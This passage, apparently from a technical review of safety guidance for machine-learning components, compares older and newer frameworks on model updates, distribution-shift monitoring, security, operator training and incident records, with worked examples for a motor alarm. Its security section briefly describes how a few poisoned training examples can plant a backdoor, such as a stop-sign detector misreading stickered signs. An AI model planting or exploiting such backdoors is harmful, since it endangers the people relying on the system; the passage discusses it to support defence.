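| Human oversight | No | Advisory roles for networks in industry | Defined roles, interfaces and training |
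| Safety argument for the trained network | No, only for its software | Safety cases for complete systems | A required argument at every AMLAS stage |

The York list therefore does not cover everything engineers of its time could do. Monitoring is the clearest example, because Nabney and colleagues recommended it for every safety-critical network only a year later. The later frameworks mainly add detail and a requirement to deal with these subjects together.

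**Adaptation.** The 2019 objectives apply only when a model changes without going through the full development process again, for example by learning in service or through nightly updates.

Developers must first prevent inappropriate changes. Suppose the original motor alarm catches 28 of the 31 recorded overloads, six of the seven bearing failures and both coolant blockages, or 36 events out of 40. An update catches every overload and bearing failure but neither blockage, so its total rises to 38 even though it has lost the ability to detect one kind of failure. Alexander and colleagues suggest setting a minimum performance for each important situation, and this update would fail the one for coolant blockages. They acknowledge that rare situations are harder to protect, since nobody may have thought to include them.

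The model must also behave acceptably before, during and after the change. One copy can keep working while another receives the update, or a car can be updated while it is parked and empty. If the update fails, the system can return to the last working version. Returning to that version does not help if the update was meant to correct a serious fault, so Alexander and colleagues want every system to have a safe state that it can hold for a long time.

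The remaining 2019 objective concerns differences between copies of a model. If a manufacturer installs an update in 50 of its 1,000 vehicles first, any fault it introduces affects only those 50, but the other 950 keep any fault the update was meant to correct. The 2022 version has no separate objective for this.

Alexander and colleagues suggest that a model in service could learn only from inputs sufficiently similar to those it has seen before, so that its range expands gradually. But if the motor alarm accepts any temperature within 2 °C of an earlier one, the highest temperature it accepts can rise from 90 °C to 150 °C in 30 steps. If the motor's cooling slowly deteriorated, the alarm could learn to treat dangerous temperatures as normal. A fixed upper limit would prevent this but would also restrict what the alarm could learn.

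The guidance does not specify how many tests an update must pass. The FDA's change control plans are more concrete because the manufacturer must agree on acceptance criteria with the regulator in advance. Bloomfield and colleagues include adaptation among their safety case templates, which gives developers a way to present the argument.

**Monitoring.** The Aston monitor checked one input at a time. SCSC also asks developers to protect against distribution shift, a statistical difference between the training data and the inputs in service. A monitor for this has to balance false warnings against missed shifts. Suppose the winding temperature normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 °C, and the monitor averages 100 independent readings a day. The daily average then has a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the monitor warns when the average is more than 2 °C from normal, it produces about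 17 false warnings a year and misses a shift of 3 °C on about 16 per cent of days. Raising the limit to 3 °C reduces the false warnings to about one a year, but the monitor then misses the same shift on half of days.

Inputs can also change their meaning without changing their distribution. If someone installs the steering controller's heading sensor backwards, every reading has the wrong sign. Vehicles drift left about as often as right, so the distribution of readings looks the same. A monitor that checks only this distribution will not detect the error while the vehicle steers the wrong way. A second sensor could reveal the mistake.

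**Security.** The York requirements deal with mistakes and faults, but an attacker can also change what a model learns. Alexander and colleagues warn that a few malicious examples in the training data can create a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular input. A road-sign detector could learn to read any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit. Even a long run of successful tests would not reveal this if none of the test signs had the sticker.

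Developers therefore need to know where their data and any ready-made models come from. They must also protect updates, since an attacker who can replace the weights controls the model. The SCSC guidance also covers people who exploit a system without altering its software, such as pedestrians who position themselves to influence a self-driving car.

The extra outputs required by the York list could help an operator, but the list does not cover what the operator should do with them. SCSC asks for reasonable demands on people, suitable interfaces, and training for users and maintainers. It notes that many small updates can add up to a large change in behaviour, so operators may need retraining even if no single update seemed important.

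Giving people more information can also have side effects. In an example from Alexander and colleagues, a diagnostic system reads doctors' notes and reacts strongly to the word "unusual". Doctors who learn this may choose their words differently, which changes the system's inputs and could make its earlier test results less relevant.

The guidance also requires enough records to reconstruct what a model did before an incident. For the motor alarm, four readings a second at four bytes each take up about 41 megabytes in 30 days. A camera that produces 30 one-megabyte images a second would need about 78 terabytes over the same period, but only 900 megabytes for 30 seconds. Before they design the system, developers have to decide how far back an investigator may need to look. Alexander and colleagues suggest treating problems found during development as if they were incidents, to check that the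 records are enough to explain them.
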